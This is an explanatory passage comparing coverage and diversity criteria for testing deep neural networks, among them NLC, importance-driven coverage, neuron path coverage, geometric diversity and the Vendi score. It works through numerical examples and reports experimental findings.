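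NLC was designed to meet eight requirements for a criterion. Four concern the activations: a criterion should treat them as continuous numbers, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. The other four are practical: it should be able to use training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation when a new input arrives, and need no settings from the user. As expected, NLC is the only one of the 13 criteria in its designers' comparison that meets all eight.

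The calculation starts with the variance of each neuron's output o over the test set, where E stands for the average:

variance = E[(o − E[o])²]

For two neurons with outputs a and b, the covariance measures whether they rise and fall together:

covariance = E[(a − E[a]) × (b − E[b])]

It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance matrix of a layer with m neurons is an m-by-m table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. NLC adds up the absolute values of all its entries, divides by their number, and then sums over the layers:

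layer score = (1 / m²) × (sum of the absolute values of all entries)

NLC = sum of the layer scores

Adding a useful picture to a test set can lower the layer score, as the classifier of cars and faces shows. Suppose its nose neuron and its red neuron each output 4 when they detect their feature and 0 otherwise. A test set with a red car and a pale face then gives the activation pairs (0, 4) and (4, 0). Both variances are 4 and the covariance is −4, so the layer score is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4. A face with a red nose is the only picture that can expose the network's error, and adding it gives a third pair, (4, 4). The variances fall to 3.56 and the covariance changes to −1.78, so the layer score drops to 2.67.

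Part of this drop comes from the covariances. NLC adds their absolute values, so its score is higher when neurons vary together, or in exact opposition, than when they vary independently. But a test set covers more combinations of two features when the features vary independently. The second requirement, to capture correlations, can be met whether a correlation raises or lowers the score. For a tester who wants varied combinations, correlations should lower the score, but in NLC they raise it.

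### A score that can fall

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall when the test set grows, so they update the score only when a new input raises it and otherwise ignore the input. In the example, the score would stay at 4 and the red-nosed face would not count.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this remedy creates a new problem because adding tests can lower the variance. A coverage criterion must be monotonic, meaning that adding tests can never lower it. Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also devised surprise adequacy. The paper's example is a single neuron that can output negative numbers. Two inputs with activations +10 and −10 give a variance of (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two more inputs with activations +5 and −5 lowers it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the larger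 set still includes the first two inputs.

With the update rule, the score depends on the order of the inputs. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the variance is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when she adds +10 and −10. If she runs +10 and −10 first, the variance is 100 and stays there because the rule discards +5 and −5.

To measure the effect of order, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three network designs on two image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the lowest NLC score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A tester could fix the order, but another order might reverse the ranking of two test sets whose NLC scores differ by only a few per cent.

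### No maximum, and one dominant layer

NLC also has no upper bound. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues start from the textbook definition of a coverage criterion as a rule that imposes specific requirements on a test set. A tester can count the branches she has covered and decide when to stop, but she can't tell from an NLC of 500 how much remains. For ordinary test images on six networks, Yuan and colleagues report increases in NLC over the training data from 0.61 to 20,327.5. Surprise adequacy is unbounded too, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo turned it into coverage by adding a bound and buckets. Doing the same for NLC would require user settings that its eighth requirement rules out.

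The score depends partly on the scale of the activations. In a network whose neurons use max(0, …), an engineer could double the outputs of one hidden layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network would give the same answers, but every variance and covariance of the doubled outputs would be four times as large.

Because NLC adds up the layers without adjusting for scale, a layer with large outputs can dominate the total. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of NLC for every network and image collection they tried. They note as a possible defence that late layers hold the more abstract and meaningful features. But the last layer here is probably the output layer, because Yuan and colleagues count 990 more neurons in the ImageNet version of one network than in the CIFAR-10 version, which matches the difference between 1,000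 classes and ten. If it is the output layer, NLC mostly measures output diversity and adds little about how the network reached its outputs.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest reporting each layer's score separately. But one test set may then score higher on an early layer and another on a late one, so that neither is more diverse overall.

### What the sum loses

Even within one layer, the sum discards information about how the neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compare two covariance matrices for three neurons, given here row by row:

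First: (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 1), (0, 1, 4)

Second: (4, 0, 2), (0, 4, 0), (2, 0, 4)

In the first, neuron 2 has a weak correlation with each of the other two. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a stronger correlation with each other, and neuron 2 varies independently. The absolute values add up to 16 in both, so NLC gives them the same score. The sum also counts each variance once but each covariance twice, because the matrix has one entry for neurons 1 and 2 and another for neurons 2 and 1.

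Kim, Humbatova and colleagues propose the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of points, and its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's main directions. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it grows with the volume of the cloud. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall almost together, the cloud is thin in one direction and the determinant is small. The researchers also consider the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of the variances (unrelated to an activation trace).

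| Summary of the matrix | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| NLC's layer score | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Sum of the variances | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5.41 | 6 |
| Determinant | 56 | 48 |

The first matrix has the higher determinant and the second has the higher largest eigenvalue, so which test set counts as more diverse depends on which of the two measures is used. The determinant is the better measure if diversity means filling the space of activations. It also gives the more sensible result for the cars and faces, where adding the red-nosed face raises it from 0 to about 9.5.

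However, the determinant is not monotonic either. For a single neuron it equals the variance, so it falls from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example. It also takes longer to compute. A more serious problem is that it can be zero for small test sets, however varied they are. The traces of 100 frames span at most 99 directions around their average, so in any layer with 100 or more neurons, the cloud is flat in at least one direction and the determinant is zero. The critics call the determinant promising and mention that volume-based measures might give a continuous score that never falls. Geometric diversity is also based on volume, but it uses features of the inputs.

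### Whether testers need a score that never falls

Yuan and colleagues reject the comparison with code coverage because a line of code either runs or does not, whereas neuron outputs are continuous and neurons act together. Yuan and colleagues set no maximum for NLC because nobody can currently eliminate mispredictions, and they advise developers to make it as high as they can.

Their best evidence comes from generating tests. Starting from 1,000 images, a program repeatedly applied changes such as blurring, rotation or a different brightness, and kept an altered image only if the change was small enough and raised the chosen score. On CIFAR-10, one network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced with NLC, against 4,730 of 10,000 produced with random changes. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448, and the mispredictions covered 732 classes with NLC and 595 with random changes.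 Many of these mispredictions may share a cause. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues still accept this experiment as properly designed and agree that NLC can guide test generation, but they dispute a separate experiment in which Yuan and colleagues assumed in advance which test sets were more diverse.

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a score. Coverage records what a test set has reached, so adding tests cannot lower it. Variance is half the mean squared difference between two inputs drawn at random from the set. Suppose a tester has 50 varied driving frames and adds 50 near-identical ones from a dry motorway. The set still tests everything it did before, so its coverage should not fall. But two frames drawn at random now differ less on average, so a measure of average diversity should fall.

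Guo and colleagues distinguish three uses of coverage: judging whether a test set is adequate, generating new inputs, and selecting which inputs to label. To judge a test set that grows over the years, a team needs a score that does not drop when someone adds a harmless test, and ideally one with a maximum. Generating inputs only requires a score that shows whether the latest change was an improvement, so the score does not need a maximum.

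The tester who can pay for 100 labelled frames is choosing between sets of the same size, so she doesn't need a monotonic score. A drop when she swaps a snowy frame for another motorway frame is useful information. She would do better to calculate NLC without the update rule, which would also stop the score from depending on the order of the frames. But a set can have high variance and little variety. If a neuron's output can lie anywhere between −10 and +10, its variance is highest when half the frames give −10 and half give +10. Fifty copies of a frame that gives −10 and fifty of one that gives +10 would achieve that, and replacing some of the copies with frames that give −5 or +5 would lower the score.

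## Counting only the neurons that drive the decision

Activations can vary a lot in neurons that don't affect the network's answer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network answers "yes" when neuron 1 is above 0.5 and ignores neuron 2. Set A contains two inputs with the activations (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 1). Set B contains two inputs with the activations (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5).

NLC, which Yuan and colleagues compute from variances and covariances, is 0.0625 for set A, because neuron 2 has a variance of 0.25 and every other entry in the covariance matrix is zero. In set B only neuron 1 varies, with a variance of 0.0001, so NLC is 0.000025. Set A scores 2,500 times as high as set B, even though both inputs in set A produce "yes" and the inputs in set B produce both answers.

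Gerasimou and colleagues object that neuron coverage and the finer criteria derived from it also count neurons that add confidence to a wrong class, so a tester learns little about the causal link between the test set and the network's decisions. Their method, DeepImportance, first finds the neurons that contribute most to the output and then measures variation only in those neurons.

### Tracing an output back to neurons

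DeepImportance finds these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining single decisions. It starts from the network's output for one input, before the conversion to probabilities, and shares that number out among the neurons of the previous layer. It then repeats the step, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In a fully connected layer, neuron j receives the relevance

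R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε) ] × R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight between neuron j and neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that neuron k has already received. The sum over i covers all neurons in the same layer as j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron gets a larger share of R_k if it is more active or has a stronger connection.

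Suppose three neurons with activations 4, 2 and 6 feed an output neuron through the weights 1, 2 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives the neurons' relevances, 4, 4 and 0, which sum to the output of 8. The most active neuron receives no relevance because the output does not depend on it. Suppose also that, one layer earlier, neuron P supplied 1 and neuron Q supplied 3 of the first neuron's activation of 4, and P supplied all of the second neuron's activation. P then receives a relevance of 1 + 4 = 5 and Q receives 3.

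The relevances again add up to 8. By the conservation property, the total in every layer equals the output, apart from the small effect of ε. If the constant b contributed to a neuron's output, the method spreads b's share over the inputs to that neuron.

Gerasimou and colleagues distinguish relevance from sensitivity, which measures how much the output would change if a neuron changed slightly. A neuron with activation 5 and weight 1 contributes 5 to the output, and one with activation 0.1 and weight 10 contributes 1. The first neuron is more relevant, but the same small change in the second would alter the output ten times as much. They prefer relevance because it accounts for the decision the network actually made.

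### From relevance to a coverage score

DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals. In most of the experiments these come from the last hidden layer, and m lies between 6 and 12.

The next step divides the activations of each chosen neuron into clusters of similar values. Unlike KMNC's equal sections, these clusters depend on where the training activations lie. DeepImportance tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best average silhouette, a measure of how well each value fits its cluster:

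silhouette = (B − A) / max(A, B)

A is the average distance from a value to the others in its cluster, and B is the average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. If a neuron outputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 5.2 on five training images, the obvious clusters are the three low values and the two high ones. For the value 0.1, A is 0.1 and B is 5, which gives a silhouette of 0.98.

Each test input falls into one cluster per chosen neuron, the one whose centre is closest to its activation. Together these form a combination, such as "neuron 1 low, neuron 2 high". Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC) is the share of all possible combinations that the test set reaches:

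IDC(T) = combinations reached by at least one input in T / all combinations

Unlike NLC, this score has a maximum, never falls when someone adds a test, and doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. It also handles the earlier example of the classifier that mistakes anything with a red nose for a car. Suppose the method picks the nose neuron and the red neuron and finds a low and a high cluster for each, which gives four combinations. A red car and a pale face cover two of them. Adding a face with a red nose, which exposes the error, covers a third and raises IDC from 2/4 to 3/4.

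Gerasimou and colleagues say that IDC measures the semantic diversity of a test set. They reason that each neuron responds to particular features of the input, so inputs with similar features should produce similar activations, and different clusters of activations should represent different features. A new combination of clusters then counts as a new set of features. But IDC measures variety in content such as rain or cyclists only if the clusters correspond to that content.

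The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. Six neurons with three clusters each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and twelve give 531,441. Each input reaches only one combination, so the tester with 100 labelled driving frames can cover at most 14% of the 729. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, a small digit network, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations even with two clusters per neuron. Gerasimou and colleagues leave m to the tester and suggest a higher value for safety-critical systems, which need finer tests.

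IDC does not always separate the two sets in the opening example either. Neuron 2 has zero weight, so relevance propagation gives it no relevance, and with m = 1 the method correctly picks neuron 1. If the training activations cluster around 0.2 and 0.8, the border between the clusters is 0.5, and set B reaches both clusters while set A reaches one. But if they cluster around 0.2 and 0.9, the border is 0.55, so both inputs in set B fall into the low cluster and each set scores 1/2. The clusters depend on where training activations are dense, so the border between them may not be where the network changes its answer.

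### Experiments with DeepImportance

Gerasimou and colleagues tested the method on three digit-recognition networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5), a 20-layer network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and Dave-2, a steering network for the Udacity driving frames.

To check that the chosen neurons matter, the researchers altered the most relevant pixels of each test image, up to 10% of the total, and measured how much the activations changed. The six or eight neurons chosen by DeepImportance changed much more than the same number of random neurons (4.79 against 1.09 on LeNet-4, for example, and 2.83 against 1.16 on Dave-2). But the researchers had used relevance propagation to pick both the pixels and the neurons, and this method favours neurons with large activations, which can change more. They also did not measure whether changing those neurons would change the network's answer.

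A second experiment tested whether IDC responds to semantic diversity. For each test set, Gerasimou and colleagues made what they call a "semantically diverse" copy, with noise in the 2% most relevant pixels, and a "numerically diverse" copy, with noise in the same number of random pixels. They added each copy separately to the original set. With six neurons, IDC was as follows.

| Network | Original set | Plus noise in random pixels | Plus noise in relevant pixels |
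|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Noise in relevant pixels gave a higher IDC score than noise in random pixels on every network, and also with 8, 10 and 12 neurons. Most other criteria gave the higher score to noise in random pixels. KMNC on Dave-2, for instance, was 50.9% with noise in random pixels and 46.6% with noise in relevant ones. This supports the claim that IDC is more sensitive to what the network uses.

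The effect is small, however. Random noise raised IDC by 3.4 to 8.5 percentage points, and moving the noise to relevant pixels added only 0.8 to 2.5 more. On every network except Dave-2, that gain was smaller than the standard deviation over five runs. The label "semantically diverse" also overstates the change, because a driving frame with 200 noisy pixels still shows the same road in the same weather. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether IDC would rise if the tester added rain or a roundabout.

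The table also shows that a full score is hard to reach. Gerasimou and colleagues report between 64 and 486 combinations for six neurons, yet the 5,614 Udacity test frames reached less than a fifth of them on Dave-2. Some of the unreached combinations may be impossible, because the activations of neurons in a layer often rise and fall together, and a tester can't easily tell an impossible combination from a rare one.

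Gerasimou and colleagues compared the effect of adding adversarial examples with that of adding a noisy copy of the test set, which the networks still classified with 97.4% accuracy on average. DeepGauge had no such control when it doubled the test set with adversarial examples. On LeNet-4, IDC with six neurons rose from 58.8% to 62.0% with the noisy copy and to between 62.8% and 66.5% with four kinds of attack. Adversarial examples thus raised IDC more than harmless noise did, though by only 0.8 points for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Neuron boundary coverage rose far more with some attacks, from 7.9% to 41.0% for one of them, but did not change for Carlini-Wagner.

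The score also depends on the layer, so two teams that chose different layers could not compare their scores. For LeNet-5's ordinary test images, IDC with six neurons was 12.5% in the first convolutional layer and 35.8% in the last hidden layer. Noise in relevant pixels raised the score by 3.1 points in the convolutional layer and 7.6 points in the hidden layer. Gerasimou and colleagues recommend the last hidden layer because it holds the most meaningful features.

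Independent evidence on IDC is scarce. Aghababaeyan and colleagues shortlisted it for their study of coverage and faults but left it out of the final comparison. In the closest thing to a replication, researchers who developed a competing criterion rewrote IDC for a different programming framework.

### Following the decision through several layers

That competitor is neuron path coverage. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses relevance propagation, but it selects the important neurons in every layer, separately for each input. In each layer, it takes the neurons with the highest positive relevance until their total exceeds a share α of the output. For example, if the output is 10 and α is 0.8, the total must exceed 8. If the relevances are 5, 4, 2 and −1, the first two neurons are kept because they add up to 9. The neurons kept in all layers form the input's critical decision path.

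Every training input has such a path, so there are far too many to compare with each test. Xie and colleagues group the paths of each predicted class into a few clusters (four or seven in the main experiments) and merge each cluster into one typical path. The typical path keeps a neuron if it occurs in more than a chosen share of the cluster's paths.

The structural version of the score, SNPC, compares a test input's path with each typical path of its predicted class. In each layer, it divides the number of neurons the two paths share by the number in either path. If the input's path contains neurons 1, 3 and 4 and the typical path contains 3, 4, 5 and 6, the similarity is 2/5. SNPC divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets for each layer and typical path, and reports the share of all buckets that the test set reaches. A second version, ANPC, finds the most similar training input in each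 cluster and measures how far its activations along the typical path differ from the test input's.

Xie and colleagues set the outputs of the chosen neurons to zero to test directly whether they affect the answer. In a five-layer digit network, the paths contained on average 12.8% of the neurons in each layer. Switching these off changed 95.8% of the predictions, while switching off all the others changed only 1.9%. This is much stronger evidence that relevance propagation finds influential neurons than the distances Gerasimou and colleagues measured.

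A handful of neurons may still not be enough. In a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, switching off the whole path changed every prediction, but switching off the most relevant fifth of it changed only 9.1%. One possible explanation is redundancy. Suppose a network labels an image "face" when a score exceeds 1, and the nose neuron and a skin neuron each add 3 to that score. Each gets half of the relevance, but switching off either one leaves the score at 3 and the label unchanged. In such a network, the few neurons that IDC tracks may each be relevant even if switching off any one of them wouldn't change the prediction.

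The paths also differ within a class. In the digit network, two images from the same cluster had an average path similarity of 0.71. For images of the same digit from different clusters, the average was 0.38, about the same as the 0.39 between different digits. Some gap was inevitable because clustering groups similar paths together, but the sample images that Xie and colleagues show also differ visibly between clusters. One cluster contains 4s that look like 9s, and another contains slightly slanted 5s. A tester cannot get this kind of variety by counting digits, and it is closer to behavioural diversity than a count of active neurons is.

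To compare criteria, Xie and colleagues took sets of 1,000 images that the network got right and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with images it got wrong. SNPC and ANPC generally rose with the share of errors, and IDC rose less steadily. All sets were the same size, so set size cannot explain the rise. However, Xie and colleagues rescaled each criterion's changes by the gap between its largest and smallest change, so the comparison shows how steadily a score rises but not how much.

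Xie and colleagues also compared the scores with output impartiality, the evenness index that Harel-Canada and colleagues use for output diversity. For sets of 500 generated images, the average correlation over four networks was 0.87 for SNPC and 0.23 for IDC. For sets of 100, it was 0.61 for SNPC and 0.30 for IDC. Xie and colleagues report an average of 0.60 for ANPC on the smaller sets, but the four ANPC results they list average 0.30, the same as IDC.

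SNPC has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it reserves separate buckets for each predicted class. If a network with ten classes assigns every image in a set to the same class, the set can reach at most a tenth of the buckets, however varied the images are. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well SNPC detects variety within a class. A weakness SNPC shares with surprise coverage is that two inputs can fall into the same bucket even if they differ from the typical path in completely different neurons.

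The extra detail takes longer to compute. For 1,000 large photographs, SNPC took 120 seconds and IDC took 13, not counting the preparation that both need on the training data. Xie and colleagues restrict their method to classifiers and say that relevance propagation does not support networks that predict a number. Gerasimou and colleagues nevertheless applied relevance propagation to Dave-2, which predicts a steering angle.

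Gerasimou and colleagues rank neurons by cumulative relevance but do not say whether they ignore its sign, which may matter. Suppose that positive steering angles mean left, and that no neuron in the last hidden layer outputs a negative number. A neuron that steers the car right then has a negative weight, and so has negative relevance in every frame where it is active. If the ranking keeps the sign, IDC would count only neurons that steer left.

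### Relevance and causes

Switching a neuron off is an intervention, and its effect can contradict the neuron's relevance score, as in the example of the face with two redundant neurons. In *CC*, Ji, Ma and colleagues propose a coverage criterion based on causality. The thesis *Causality driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems* also introduces such a criterion, because methods that rely on correlation can give misleading results when the data contain spurious relationships. Causal analysis instead examines how deliberate changes to the inputs or the model affect the outcome.

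Switching neurons off lets a tester test their influence directly instead of inferring it from activations and weights. But testing neurons one at a time would miss a redundant pair, because switching off either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. Testing every pair in a layer of 84 neurons takes 3,486 interventions per input, and larger groups take far more, so any practical causal score has to be limited to certain groups.

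Setting neurons to zero can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. When zeroing 13% of the neurons changes most predictions, part of the effect may come from this unnatural state. Xie and colleagues' control makes this less of a worry, since zeroing the other 87% was at least as unnatural and changed almost nothing.

### What the choice of neurons leaves out

A different attribution method could select different neurons and so give the same test set a different score. In the earlier example, the neurons with activations of 5 and 0.1 swap ranks when sensitivity replaces relevance. Gerasimou and colleagues acknowledge that other techniques, such as DeepLIFT, could select the neurons, and leave that comparison to future work. Xie and colleagues likewise say their approach works with any technique that can identify critical neurons. This flexibility makes the methods easier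 to improve, but it leaves testers without guidance on which technique to trust when two disagree about which test set is more diverse.

Using the training data to choose neurons causes a more serious problem for anyone looking for rare errors. Suppose a driving network is trained on 10,000 frames, of which 100 show snow. One neuron responds to lane markings and has a relevance of 1 in every frame, which totals 10,000. Another responds to the tail lights ahead and has a relevance of 20 in snow and 0 otherwise, which totals 2,000. If DeepImportance can select only one of them, it selects the lane neuron, even though the tail-light neuron has more influence on steering in snow. A neuron that never activates on the training data gets zero relevance, whatever its weights.

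Gerasimou and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that test inputs may represent edge cases if they reach combinations of clusters that no training input reached. A snowy frame might, for example, combine a low value in the lane neuron with a high value in another chosen neuron. But the combinations involve only the chosen neurons, and the clusters also come from training activations. If a neuron's highest cluster is centred on 9, activations of 10 and 50 both fall into that cluster, so IDC doesn't measure how extreme an input is. Gerasimou and colleagues also mention the option of ranking neurons by normalised relevance, which might help, depending on how the normalisation treats rare inputs.

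Neuron path coverage handles this better because it identifies the important neurons separately for each test input. The tail-light neuron would appear in the path of a snowy frame even if it appeared in no typical path, and the similarity would drop. Xie and colleagues say inputs with such low similarity trigger unknown logic, which the network may not have learned from its training data. ANPC lacks this advantage because it measures activations only along the typical path.

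Even if a method finds exactly the neurons that drive a decision, those neurons may not represent anything a person would recognise. A driving network might steer by the brightness of the upper half of the frame because the road in its training data bent left whenever the sun was low. The neuron that detects this brightness would be highly relevant, and IDC would give a higher score to a test set that varied it, although the brightness has no bearing on where the road goes. Content that the network does not represent, such as cyclists it never learned to detect, could not directly raise the score.

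Gerasimou and colleagues assume that neurons in late layers respond to meaningful features. Xie and colleagues suggest that a whole typical path may stand for a feature, such as a dog's white colour or long ears. Both teams offer some support. Gerasimou and colleagues point out that relevant noise has a larger effect in deeper layers, but this shows only that deep neurons respond to the pixels the network uses. The slanted 5s and the 4s that resemble 9s are better evidence, because people can see what the images in a cluster have in common. But these are a few examples from one small digit network, and nobody asked people to judge the clusters without knowing how the method had grouped the images.

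A tester might still want the brightness neuron to count. If the network steers by the sky, varying the sky is a good way to expose the error, and a tester working from a list of human concepts such as rain, roundabouts and cyclists might never think to do it. IDC and neuron path coverage are therefore better candidates for measuring behavioural diversity than for measuring semantic diversity, even though Gerasimou and colleagues call what IDC measures "semantic diversity".

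## Measuring diversity in the inputs rather than in the tested model

If a driving network never learned to detect cyclists, adding them to the test set barely raises an activation score, even though the test set needs them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the inputs differ from one another. They use neither the network's activations nor its outputs, because they don't trust the outputs of an inaccurate model.

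Measuring diversity in the inputs also has practical advantages. The internals of a proprietary network are often unavailable. Even with full access, a tester who wants activations must run the network on every candidate input, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider a serious obstacle when both the model and the collection of unlabelled inputs are large. Retraining the network also changes its activations, so the tester has to recalculate any activation score even though the inputs are the same.

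### Features from a second network

To compare images by content instead of by pixels, Aghababaeyan and colleagues pass each one through VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They ignore its predicted label and record the activations just after the last of its 13 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. This gives each image 512 numbers, called its features. A set of n images becomes a table with n rows and 512 columns.

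Some features have much larger values than others, so the next step rescales each column:

scaled value = (value − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

Aghababaeyan and colleagues appear to describe scaling each feature by the smallest and largest values in the set being scored, which can hide differences in diversity between sets. Suppose a feature takes the values 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 on three near-identical motorway frames, and 0, 5 and 10 on three varied frames. Scaled this way, both sets get the values 0, 0.5 and 1. A tester can keep the difference by taking the smallest and largest values from the whole pool of candidate frames.

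This method still requires running a network, and VGG-16 is much larger than the digit networks in the experiments. But the method's running time doesn't depend on the size of the tested model, and testers can store the features and reuse them whenever they retrain the model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that their main score, including feature extraction, was three to five times faster to compute than the two surprise coverage scores, although neuron coverage was faster on LeNet-5.

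### Geometric diversity

Their main score is geometric diversity (GD), which machine learning researchers already used to pick varied training sets. It treats the features of each image as an arrow from the origin and measures the volume that the arrows span:

GD(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

V is the matrix of scaled features for the set S, and det is the determinant. Each entry of the n-by-n matrix V Vᵀ is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, which equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

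If two arrows of length 1 have a cosine of c between them, the table has 1 on the diagonal and c elsewhere, so GD is 1 − c². Two similar images with a cosine of 0.9 have a GD of 0.19, and two dissimilar ones with a cosine of 0.1 have a GD of 0.99. GD is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the arrows span.

Adding an image multiplies GD by the squared distance from its vector to the space spanned by the other images' vectors. If the new image duplicates an earlier one, that distance is zero, so GD becomes zero however varied the other images are. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore delete duplicates first. Near-copies still lower GD, since adding an image with a cosine of 0.999 to an earlier one multiplies it by at most 0.002. The critics of NLC had hoped for a volume-based score that never falls as images are added.

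The same rule limits the size of the set. Three arrows in a plane have no volume, and neither do 513 arrows in 512 dimensions. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues propose taking the features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough of them. They prefer deep layers because these hold the most meaningful features, so the diversity of 1,000 images is measured with less meaningful features than the diversity of 100.

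GD also grows with the length of the feature vectors, and the scaling does not make them equally long. For two images whose vectors have a cosine of 0.9, GD is 0.19 if both vectors have length 1, but 0.76 if one has length 2. An image with high values on many features can therefore raise GD without being very different from the others. Rescaling every vector to length 1 would remove this effect.

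Long arrows can also make GD too large for a computer's usual number format. With 200 arrows of length 10, GD can reach 10⁴⁰⁰. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of GD, which ranks test sets in the same order.

### Compression distance and standard deviation

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared GD with two other scores. One was normalised compression distance (NCD), the formula behind *Test Set Diameter*. To calculate it, they compressed the table of features instead of the original files.

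The other score, which they call STD, combines the standard deviations of all m features:

STD(S) = √(variance of feature 1 + … + variance of feature m)

The sum under the root is the same sum of variances that appeared among the alternatives to NLC, but computed from VGG-16 rather than the tested network. It is easy to compute and works on large sets and sets with duplicates. But as Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out, two tight groups of images that are far apart can score higher than a more varied set. NLC has the same weakness. GD would be close to zero for the two groups, because each contains near-copies.

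### The Vendi score

A tester might want a score that accounts for near-copies without dropping to zero because of a single one. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) bases such a score on the effective number of species, which ecologists use to describe a forest. This number is ten if ten species are equally common and close to one if a single species makes up nearly all the trees. The paper extends it to items that are partly similar and have no species labels.

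The user chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two items, with 1 for an item and itself. The function must also be positive semidefinite, which means that its table of similarities K never has a negative eigenvalue. The cosine between feature arrows meets both conditions. Dividing K by the number of items n makes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

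Vendi(S) = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two images with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.45, and the score is 1.99. *VendiRL* (2025), a paper on training agents to acquire varied skills, notes that the score is easy to interpret because it ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when every item is effectively unique.

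GD and the Vendi score can rank two sets differently. In the table, all vectors have length 1, similarity is measured by the cosine, and "unrelated" means a cosine of 0.

| Set | GD | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two images, cosine 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| Two images, cosine 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Two unrelated images and a copy of one of them | 0 | 1.89 |
| 98 unrelated images and one pair with cosine 0.999 | 0.002 | 98.6 |
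| 50 unrelated pairs, cosine 0.3 within each pair | 0.009 | 95.5 |

In the last two rows, GD is higher for the set of 50 pairs, because one near-copy reduces the volume more than 50 mild similarities do. The Vendi score is higher for the set with one near-copy, where only one of the 100 images is redundant. The Vendi ranking makes more sense for a tester who pays for each label.

The Vendi score can also fall when the test set grows. Two unrelated images score 2, and adding a copy of one lowers the score to 1.89, because the set is now less evenly spread.

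A rare condition adds very little to the Vendi Score. If 99 frames are copies of one another and the hundredth is unrelated, the score is 1.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions that give different weights to common and rare items. Order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues, which gives 2 for these frames, and order 2 gives 1.02. Order 0 could help in finding rare errors, but it counts even tiny differences in full, so slight camera noise among the 99 copies can raise the score to 100.

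### Checking the scores against known differences

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested their three scores on sets whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of classes. They started with 20 sets of 100 images, all from one class, such as deer. They then replaced half the images in each set with trucks, and kept adding classes in equal shares until each set contained all ten. They assumed a good score should rise at every step.

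GD rose steadily on all the image collections tested. STD mostly rose, but dipped slightly at seven classes on handwritten digits and between nine and ten classes on CIFAR-10.

NCD barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913. Files with nothing in common score 1, so a score of 0.99 for 100 images of one class means the compressor found almost no shared content. One likely reason is that compressors detect repeated bytes, and similar feature values such as 0.498 and 0.512 share few bytes. Scoring the raw digit images gave equally poor results. Each set of 100 also took about an hour, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues dropped NCD from their later experiments. They suspect that other image formats or compressors might work better.

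The number of classes is a coarse proxy for semantic diversity, and neuron coverage would probably pass the same check because it also depends strongly on class. The experiment didn't test whether GD distinguishes 100 similar images of deer from 100 images of deer in different poses, seasons and light. Still, a score that fails the check is probably useless for finer distinctions, so the check was enough to rule out NCD in this form.

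*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer test, which splits diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Variety is the only one of the three that the class experiment changed on purpose. A set of deer and horses has as many classes as a set of deer and trucks, but lower disparity.

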